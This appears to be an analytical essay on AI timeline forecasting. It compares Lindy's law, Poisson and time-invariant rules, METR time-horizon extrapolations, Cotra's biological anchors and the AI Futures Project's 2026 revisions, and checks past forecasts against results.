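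Caves accepts Gott's reasoning for an observer who knows that something is under way but not how old it is. Once observers learn its age, they should return to their earlier beliefs about how long such things last and rule out only lifetimes shorter than that age. This gives Lindy's law only if they began with no idea of the timescale, so that the chance of lasting more than T years falls in proportion to 1/T. Under the law, a woman turning 50 would have a one in three chance of living past 150, which is wrong because everyone knows roughly how long people live.

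Forecasters know something about how long AI paradigms last, though less than they know about human lifespans. Researchers can test many ideas in months, and investors are unlikely to pay for several decades of failure. The law gives a 10% chance that nobody will match the transformer for another 81 years, which seems high for a field with so many people and so much money. Alexander recommends the law only for cases of true ignorance, and admits that he doesn't know what the distribution behind it would mean for AI.

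A question on the forecasting site Metaculus provides a small test of Lindy's law. In May 2024, will_aldred and elifland asked whether transformers would still lead on most language benchmarks at the start of 2027. The transformer was then almost seven years old, so the law gave it about a 73% chance of keeping its lead. When 13 people had answered, their combined forecast was 72%. It later rose to 98%, with 19 forecasters. The early match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that the law's estimate was close to what informed people believed at the time.

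### Counting earlier arrivals

Lindy's law uses only the date of the last advance, but Alexander's list also contains the earlier ones. The simplest way to use them is to treat paradigms as a Poisson process, in which events arrive at random at a constant average rate. If the rate is λ a year, the chance of at least one arrival in t years is

1 − e^(−λt)

If advances as big as the transformer arrive at random, at a constant average rate of one every nine years, the chance of one by the end of 2030 is 36%, no matter how long ago the last one came. Lindy's law instead treats a long wait as evidence that the rate is low. It gives a successor to the transformer about a 10% chance of arriving in the next year, but after nine more years without one, the yearly chance would be only about 5%.

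Nobody knows the rate for AI paradigms. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, show how to estimate a rate from a few arrivals without favouring any timescale in advance. If there have been S events in T years, counting from the first of them, they put the chance of no event in the next t years at

(1 + t/T)^(−S)

With a single event, this is Lindy's law. With several, the result depends on where the count starts.

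| Landmarks that count | Arrivals | Years | Chance of another by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer or bigger, since 1967 | 3 | 59 | 18% |
| Transformer or bigger, since 2010 | 2 | 16 | 36% |
| All on the list, since 1967 | 5 | 59 | 28% |
| All on the list, since 2010 | 4 | 16 | 59% |

Starting in 2010 doubles the chance because it leaves out the 43 years between the multilayer perceptron and modern deep learning. A forecaster could justify leaving them out by arguing that computers were too slow for neural networks before 2010, so those years are weak evidence about the present.

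The long gap may also come from what the list leaves out. It omits backpropagation, the standard way of training networks with several layers, which became popular in the 1980s, and the LSTM, which dates from the 1990s. People may have seen these as new paradigms at the time. Recent advances probably look bigger now than they will in 20 years. Human feedback and reasoning models may one day look like improvements to the transformer. Without those two, the list would have no new paradigm since 2017, instead of one every few years.

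Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule makes an event look too likely when the record is still short and there is good reason to expect a long wait. Both conditions may well hold for AGI paradigms for someone who shares Byrnes's view of how different the next one must be.

### More researchers and harder ideas

A constant rate of discovery seems odd for a field that keeps growing. If discoveries depend on effort, forecasters can measure the wait in researcher-years instead of calendar years. Lindy's formula still applies, and the chance of a successor by the end of 2030 becomes F/(P + F), where P is the research done since the transformer and F is the research still to be done by that date.

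More research effort doesn't always bring faster discoveries, because the easy ideas are found first. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), Davidson assumes that each 1% increase in the total research ever done on AI has the same chance of success. Each doubling of the total then also has the same chance of success, but doubling a thousand researcher-years takes only another thousand, while doubling a million takes another million. If total research grows by a steady percentage each year, the extra effort and the increasing difficulty cancel out, and discoveries arrive at a constant rate. Alexander describes the same pattern when he says that growing fields make advances at roughly even intervals.

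The table compares these assumptions for a successor to the transformer.

| What has the same chance of success each time | Growth | Chance by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | Makes no difference | 31% |
| A researcher-year | 11% more researchers each year | 46% |
| A researcher-year | 30% more researchers each year | 67% |
| A 1% increase in total research | Same percentage as since 2017 | 31% |
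| A 1% increase in total research | Twice that percentage from 2027 | 47% |

Davidson used this approach to estimate the chance of AGI by 2036 from little more than the time and effort people had already put in. His central estimate was 4% when he counted calendar years. It was 8% when he counted increases in research, because he thought the number of AI researchers was growing by about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research as a whole. It was 15% when he counted increases in the computing power behind the largest AI system. This last version makes sense if new paradigms depend mostly on better hardware, as deep learning arguably did. It also implies that a halt in spending on larger models would delay the next paradigm as well as progress with the current one.

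AI systems could supply much of the extra effort. METR thinks Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, mainly because of AI. If the search for new paradigms sped up as much, the last row of the table would apply. But inventing a paradigm is among the least well-specified tasks in research. If Byrnes is right that language models can't build on new concepts, they would help researchers much more with testing new ideas than with thinking of them. Alexander expects AI to shorten the wait and calls Lindy's law "a useful upper bound" on it.

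Counting all AI researchers also overstates how many people are looking for a new paradigm. *From AGI to ASI* predicts that paradigm shifts will come mainly in response to hitting a ceiling. Manifold's market *Is attention all you need?* is based on a bet between the researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush about whether transformers will still lead in 2027. One trader commented there that he had stopped betting against transformers because he expected researchers to mostly give up looking for new network designs and work on reinforcement learning.

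If few people have been looking since 2017, the nine years without a successor to the transformer are only weak evidence that one is hard to find. The search could go much faster if language models stalled and companies moved their researchers to it. This is probably the best argument for a wait shorter than Lindy's law gives. But the companies have not ignored the question. Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, betting that another design remains to be found that would be as big a gain as transformers were over LSTMs. LeCun has founded a company to pursue a different approach. Academics had reason to look even without a stall in language models, so their failure so far is some evidence that a successor is hard to find.

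### From invention to full use

A new method takes time to have an effect; the transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT. If a successor needed one year to reach full use, researchers would have to invent it by the end of 2029 for it to matter by the end of 2030, which would lower the chance of its arriving in time from 31% to 25%. A two-year lag would lower the chance to 18%, and with a five-year lag, any method invented from now on would come too late.

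This calculation leaves out successors that someone has already invented. Researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 as a better way to translate text, and few people could have known then that nearly all leading AI would be based on it. An equally important paper from 2023 might look just as modest today. Forecasters can allow for this by dating every paradigm from its first widely used product. By that measure, the transformer is four years old, and the formula gives a 50% chance that a successor will be in similarly wide use by the end of 2030. The result can therefore be anything from zero to 50%, depending on how a forecaster treats the lag between invention and wide use.

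Alexander expects a much shorter lag next time, because companies have already scaled up. The speed at which reasoning models improved supports his view. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 and the far stronger o3 seven months later. But OpenAI was able to build on its existing pretrained models, and outsiders don't know how long it had worked on the method before releasing o1-preview.

A method that started from scratch might take longer. The transformer suited existing chips unusually well because it can process all the words of a training passage at once. A successor that had to learn from experiences one after another, as people do, might leave most of a data centre idle. Engineers would then have to rewrite their software or even design new chips. Companies would also have to take computing power from products that were still earning money.

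Byrnes and Greenblatt disagree about how good the first version of a new paradigm would be. Byrnes expects it to go from unimpressive to superintelligent with very little further research. Greenblatt expects a new technology to work badly at first, and thinks that whoever first reaches a given level of capability will probably need a lot of computing power. He gave about a 3% chance that a small team with fewer than 32 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would make that leap in under two weeks. He gave about a 10% chance to a smaller surprise, in which AI suddenly jumps ahead by at least two years of ordinary progress before it can fully automate AI research.

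## What each choice implies for dates, and how such forecasts have fared

To see what the choice of curve does to a date, take the month-long software job again, but start in November 2025, so that a year of later results can serve as a check. Claude Opus 4.5 came out that month, with a time horizon of about 4.8 hours. The number of doublings from there to a working month of 167 hours is

log₂(167 / 4.8) ≈ 5.1

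| Past that the forecaster extrapolates | Doubling time | Month-long job | Horizon expected in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's whole record | 7 months | November 2028 | 16 hours |
| Models since 2024 | 3.5 months | May 2027 | 52 hours |
| Models since 2024, with a ceiling of 100 hours | 3.5 months at first | Never | 35 hours |

By November 2026 the best models had reached about 40 hours. METR changed its tasks during the year, so the comparison is rough, but the forecast based on the whole record was clearly too low. The curve with a 100-hour ceiling, which never reaches a month, came closest. This is not evidence for that particular ceiling, since a ceiling of 1,000 hours would have given 49 hours. Only a low ceiling, such as the Wharton curve's three and a half hours, is quickly proved wrong.

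A forecaster who is unsure which curve is right can mix them. The next table does this for three sets of weights. It also assumes an 80% chance that each true doubling time lies between two thirds and one and a half times the figure above.

| Weight on 3.5 months | Weight on 7 months | Weight on the ceiling | Median date | Chance of still waiting after 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 10% | October 2027 | 11% |
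| 40% | 40% | 20% | June 2028 | 22% |
| 20% | 40% | 40% | August 2029 | 42% |

The chance of a long wait is almost exactly the weight given to the ceiling. The median date depends on both the ceiling and the speed, and there is no median date if the ceiling gets a weight of 50% or more. None of these mixtures has an average date, because each includes some chance that the event never happens.

If the forecaster gives the two speeds equal weight, the median date is June 2028, 13 months after the fast curve's date and five months before the slow curve's. This median is a fair summary of the forecaster's uncertainty.

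### Hanson's centuries and Cotra's 2050s

Fitting one curve to the whole record can give a late date. *AI Progress Estimate* gives Hanson's 2012 guess that AI had covered 5 to 10% of the distance to human-level ability in 20 years, without noticeable acceleration. A few colleagues at a conference roughly agreed. At a constant speed, the rest would take another 180 to 380 years, so he forecast a century or more.

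The weakness of the 380-year estimate is that it assumes constant speed. If ability instead doubles every five years, a field that has covered 5% of the distance is 4.3 doublings from the end and will get there in about 22 years. Nobody had defined what 5% of the distance meant, so the answers could not show which calculation was appropriate.

The experts did not seem to believe the linear extrapolation. Grace (2015) pointed out in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* that when asked for a date, they put human-level AI 30 or 40 years away, while their estimates of recent progress implied it was centuries away.

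Hanson also chose his reference class deliberately, asking about each field as researchers had conceived it 20 years earlier, because anyone looking back can pick out areas that happened to do well. This avoids that bias but gives most of the weight to methods that deep learning was about to replace. Some respondents whose answers he later added to the post reported a change. In 2016, Henry Kautz said language research had come 10% of the way, with noticeable acceleration in the last five years. A forecaster who had used only those five years would have had a much better guide, despite having much less data.

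Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" used a different method to forecast human-level AI in the 2050s. She estimated how much computation training such a system would take, mostly by comparison with the brain, and then how quickly developers would reach that amount. The second estimate is an aggregate curve of effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms.

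Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces most of the error to one input. Cotra expected algorithms to become 30% more efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 200%. Because of this and smaller errors in the same direction, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. At constant rates, growing by the required 12 or so orders of magnitude takes 22 years at the slower pace and 12 at the faster one. Her full model was more complicated, but a later version, rerun with the corrected figures, gives 2030.

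The 30% came mainly from a single paper about image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 system, halved every 16 months. That is an improvement of about 68% a year. Cotra lowered that rate because she thought such a narrow, well-defined problem would improve unusually fast. She told readers that she had spent less time on this estimate than on any other part of the model. Later research found that algorithms instead improve much faster on hard tasks at the frontier than on tasks AI can already do well.

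Neither forecast has strictly failed, since neither date has passed and 2030 is itself only a forecast. But Hanson's linear scale poorly predicted what language models did next, while Cotra's method has held up except for one input. The paradigm question hardly mattered in her case, because she correctly assumed that deep learning would keep improving with scale and still got a date that now looks about 20 years too late.

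### How hard each further doubling is

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*, starts from METR's time horizons. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a leading company's entire coding staff. The forecaster extends METR's exponential to a horizon that seems long enough for this, then adjusts the date. Slower growth in computing power or staff would push it back, and AI that speeds up research would bring it forward. Even without that speedup, the horizon might grow faster than exponentially, because an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which no exponential ever reaches.

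The model therefore lets each doubling be easier or harder than the one before. If the first takes d months and each later one takes g times as long as its predecessor, n doublings take

d · (1 − gⁿ) / (1 − g)

The model applies this to effective compute, but the effect is easiest to see in months. The table assumes the first doubling takes four months.

| g | Two doublings | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
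| 0.9 | 7.6 months | 26 months |
| 1 | 8 months | 40 months |
| 1.1 | 8.4 months | 64 months |

The models of November 2026 are about two doublings short of a month-long job, so g makes almost no difference to when models can do one. For a milestone ten doublings away, changing g by 10% in either direction moves the date by a year or two. With g at 0.9, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa found that changing g alone could move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, and he doubted that time horizons were defined well enough to settle the question.

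The AI Futures Project had similar doubts about its own method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. They assume that the gain, uplift minus one, grows exponentially. If it doubles every D months, the wait is

D · log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

where u is today's uplift and U is the uplift at which the Automated Coder arrives. Daniel Kokotajlo put u at 2, U at 20 and D at five months. That gives 21 months from August 2026, or May 2028.

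The end point matters less here than it does with time horizons. Raising U from 20 to the full model's 32 adds less than four months. But the result is sensitive to today's uplift, which is hard to measure. Anthropic's staff estimated it at 4 in an April survey, and a METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought its figures were too low because people who found AI most useful were less likely to take part. With the other two numbers unchanged, an uplift of 4 brings the date forward to September 2027, and 1.04 pushes it back to spring 2030.

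The growth rate comes from a very narrow reference class. The figure from Anthropic's staff surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which would mean the gain doubled every two months. The team lengthened this doubling time to about three and a half months because one model, Mythos Preview, was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo raised it to five out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower.

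A third method extrapolates revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI. All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which he took as some reason for confidence. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the inputs. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the team may have unconsciously leaned towards numbers that confirmed its existing views.

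None of these methods sets a separate limit on how far each paradigm can go. Forecasters account for doubts about language models afterwards, by adjusting the results by hand. In December 2025, for example, Eli Lifland moved the model's median from late 2030 to mid-2032 because of possible data shortages and unnoticed mistakes in the model. Kokotajlo was unimpressed by most claims about the limits of the current paradigm, but thought that continual learning and the amount of data models need could be real limits.

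### A model without time horizons

Kwa built a smaller alternative, with eight parameters instead of 33. It leaves out time horizons and follows the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, f, which rises along an S-curve:

f = σ(v · (log(C · S) − log E))

Here σ is the logistic function, C is computing power, S is software efficiency, and E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks. The parameter v measures how quickly automation rises with effective compute. This S-curve levels off because AI can't automate more than 100% of tasks, not because a paradigm runs out.

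A simplified version of Kwa's model shows where the date comes from. Kwa assumes that in January 2026 software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold. The middle of his range for the share of tasks AI could do at that point is 37.5%. Starting from there, if effective compute kept growing at the same rate, the share would reach 99% in 2031 with a middling value of v. Across his range for v, the date runs from about the end of 2028 to 2034. The full model also includes AI's help with research and slower growth in computing power after 2029, and its median is 2032.

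Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless governments or companies deliberately slow AI down or progress stalls. By a stall he means that growth in computing power and staff slows around 2030, nobody finds a breakthrough in network design, and companies run out of new ways to turn resources into better models. He notes that companies have already scaled up pretraining, human feedback, reinforcement learning and the computing power used per answer, and that one or two more such methods might be enough.

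This is a conditional version of the paradigm view. The 2032 median holds if new methods keep arriving, but the model includes no probability that they will. A reader who thinks there is a 30% chance that they will stop would reduce the probability of each early date by 30% and spread the difference over a long range of later dates.

### The AI Futures Project's revisions in 2026

Forecasters who watch the same trend closely tend to shift their forecasts together. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, researchers at the AI Futures Project moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. The shift to later dates was due more to better modelling than to new evidence. The December 2025 model put full coding automation three to five years later than the previous model did, mainly because it projected that AI would speed up research less in the years before then.

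The table gives the team's median dates for the Automated Coder.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

The April change is partly a change of reference class. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had replaced the set of tasks behind the measurements. The doubling time stayed at 196 days for the whole record but fell from 165 days to 131 for models since 2023, so a forecaster who used the whole record had no reason to revise. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) used the recent trend and shortened its estimates of the present doubling time from five and a half months to four (Kokotajlo) and four and a half (Lifland). Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would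 need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that alone brings the date forward by about six months.

In August the medians differed by just over two years, but Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of an Automated Coder by April 2030, while Lifland did not reach 90% until October 2070.

The largest revision came on 10 November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took the assessment to mean that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Even the most aggressive of their August forecasts had given less than a 4% chance of that by November. They all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development down. This milestone is harder than the Automated Coder because it makes human researchers obsolete as well as programmers. In August, even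 Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the team, had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

The old model's updated median for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027, based only on simulations in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 times in May made the median later, because progress in the remaining simulations was accelerating less sharply. Several simple extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

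Filtering is a sensible way to use new evidence if the model is right and only its settings were uncertain. When the evidence was very unlikely under the model, the model itself may be wrong, and the few simulations that remain come from extreme combinations of settings that nobody has tested. The team was still looking for the cause and had not reached a strong conclusion. The simple extrapolations are less prone to this problem, but they rely on very short records. Mowshowitz thought the revisions went in the right direction but too far, and put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

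### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

A much larger group gave far later dates in an April and May survey, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance of a date before 2039. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on other kinds of questions, gave 2047.

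Those medians leave out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. Including it moves the experts' median to roughly the late 2050s.

The panel's forecasts differ from the AI Futures Project's partly because the project answers a different question, what would happen if companies went as fast as they could. But the panel's answers about METR's benchmark suggest that it also expected progress to slow. In April, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which means doubling every seven months, METR's long-run rate. At that rate, the horizon would reach eight hours in autumn 2027, yet the median expert expected eight hours only by 2030. These medians come from separate questions and may not be fully consistent, but a gap of two or three years is hard to explain unless many experts expected a slowdown.

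The near-term figure was out of date before the survey closed. On 8 May METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

### Forecasts that can be checked

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI researchers also underestimated it, and the heads of AI companies were usually a little too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was around 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved such a problem in September 2026, about 28 years before the median forecast.

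Todd had expected faster progress than most, but his forecasts missed in the same direction. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last or give way to the old one, so many of his numbers were about halfway between the two. Over 18 months, a doubling time of seven months gives sixfold growth and one of four months gives 23-fold. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 12-fold, about half what the faster trend produces. This hedge was reasonable because it limited the error to about a factor of two whichever trend continued, while choosing the wrong trend would have meant an error of about a factor of four.

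Cotra's January forecast of 24 hours was a similar compromise. The long-run trend implied just under 20 hours, and she went higher because recent doublings might have been faster.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, checked their own scenario, in which AI progress accelerates sharply up to 2027. They estimated that actual progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted, and later revised this to 75%. By August the team's range was 70 to 90%. On time horizons, progress was 1.04 times as fast as their model's central path, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve they had originally published, which contained an error.

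The table lists some of the numerical forecasts. LiveCodeBench Pro uses programming-contest problems, and SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix faults in real software.

| Forecaster | Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Todd | FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd | LiveCodeBench Pro | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Cotra | Horizon at 50% success | 24 hours by the end of 2026 | About 40 hours by November |
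| Median expert on the panel | Horizon at 80% success | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
| Superforecasters | Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July |
| *AI 2027* | Annualised revenue of the largest AI company | $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| *AI 2027* | SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |

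Some forecasts of slower progress cannot be judged yet. In August 2025, Greenblatt thought it unlikely that AI would complete month-long tasks 80% of the time by the start of 2028. Todd expects an 80% horizon of about six hours at the end of 2026. The horizon would then need nearly five more doublings to reach a month, which would take until the middle of 2028 at the pace METR has recently measured. So Greenblatt may well be right, even though progress since his forecast has been faster than he expected.

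The early-2026 prediction that reinforcement learning would run short of extra computing power is also unresolved. A steady slowdown to the seven-month rate by 2027 would have raised the horizon from 4.8 hours to about 29 hours after a year. The measured 40 hours is higher, but the difference is within METR's usual error.

A claim that progress was accelerating beyond its trend since 2024 has done less well on at least one test. In spring 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* estimated that Mythos should have an 80% horizon of about six hours if it was as far ahead as Anthropic's own index suggested, and called this a key result to watch. METR measured about half that. The result favoured a continuation of the trend, but it is weak evidence because METR tested an early version on tasks that were becoming too short for it.

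Most of the measures above are benchmarks that computers can grade. When Naam compared the same forecasts with actual work inside OpenAI and Google, the forecasts looked far too fast. *AI 2027* implied horizons more than 100 times as long as the companies' own figures, and OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than in extrapolations of METR's chart.

The size of that gap is uncertain. Naam reconstructs a METR-style horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success for September, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure of about 12 minutes. Using Todd's figure of six hours for the end of the year, the ratio would be about 30. But revenue also beat most forecasts, and it doesn't depend on benchmarks, so the faster progress was not confined to tests.

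### What eighteen months of results can settle

These results are not fully independent. Forecasts of FrontierMath, programming contests and time horizons could all have been too low because the speed-up of 2024 lasted. If so, the seven misses are closer to one observation than to seven. They show that the recent trend was a better guide than the whole record in 2025 and 2026, but not how often recent trends are better guides in general.

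The worked example shows roughly how strongly the time horizons alone can favor one doubling time over another. Suppose METR's figures for November 2025 and November 2026 are each accurate to within a factor of two, 95% of the time. A rise from 4.8 to 40 hours is then about five times as likely if the horizon doubles every 3.5 months as if it doubles every seven months. If each doubling time is uncertain, as in the mixture above, the ratio falls to about two.

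The same rise is slightly more likely with a ceiling of 100 hours than with none. A forecaster who treated the three curves as exact and started with 40% on the fast curve, 40% on the slow one and 20% on the one with the ceiling would now give them 57%, 11% and 32%. This forecaster should now expect the month-long job sooner if it comes at all, but should also give a higher chance that it never comes by this route.

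That result depends on placing the ceiling just above the present level. Someone who considered a wide range of ceilings equally likely would have ruled out the lowest ones during the year and become less worried about the rest. The data can't show which starting assumption is right.

The curves would be easier to tell apart after another year. By the end of 2027, the fast curve gives a horizon of more than 500 hours, the slow one about 150, and the one with a ceiling about 90. METR could distinguish the fast curve from the other two if it had enough tasks that take people several months. The slow curve's horizon would still be less than twice that of the curve with a ceiling.

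### When AI speeds up its own development

All the dates so far treat research as something that happens at its own pace. If AI does more and more of it, a steady exponential will eventually be too slow. In Kwa's model, the growth rate of software efficiency S is

R / S^β

where R is the amount of research done and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With β at 0.5, a 100-fold gain in efficiency makes further progress ten times harder, so R has to grow tenfold just to keep the pace constant. Progress accelerates only if AI adds research faster than that.

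Davidson divides the question into three links: how much research labour a better model supplies, how much that labour adds to total research when experiments also need computing power, and how much better the next model becomes as a result. He thinks recent evidence has greatly strengthened the first link and slightly strengthened the other two. The second link is the least certain. Faster progress at Anthropic counts against the view that extra labour is nearly useless without extra computing power, but not against the more moderate view that limited computing power will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. Davidson now expects full automation of AI research sooner than he did, but he is less confident than the AI Futures Project that progress would then keep accelerating.

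For a forecaster who uses one overall curve, a speedup from AI doing more of the research matters much more for distant milestones than for near ones. If the horizon doubles once at the recent pace and once at twice that pace, the month-long job arrives about two months earlier than if both doublings happened at the recent pace. Over ten doublings, the difference could be years. The speedup also makes it harder to choose data, because a record from the years when people did nearly all the research may be a poor guide to the years when AI does much of it.

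If each paradigm has its own curve, AI assistance makes progress reach the ceiling sooner but doesn't necessarily raise it. Doubling the speed of all progress in the 40/40/20 mixture from November 2025 onwards would move the median date from June 2028 to about March 2027, but would reduce the chance of still waiting after 2030 only from 22% to 20%. To shorten that tail, the AI available at the ceiling would have to help find the next paradigm. The stall might be brief if language models can do most AI research by then, and much longer if Byrnes is right that they have trouble with new concepts.
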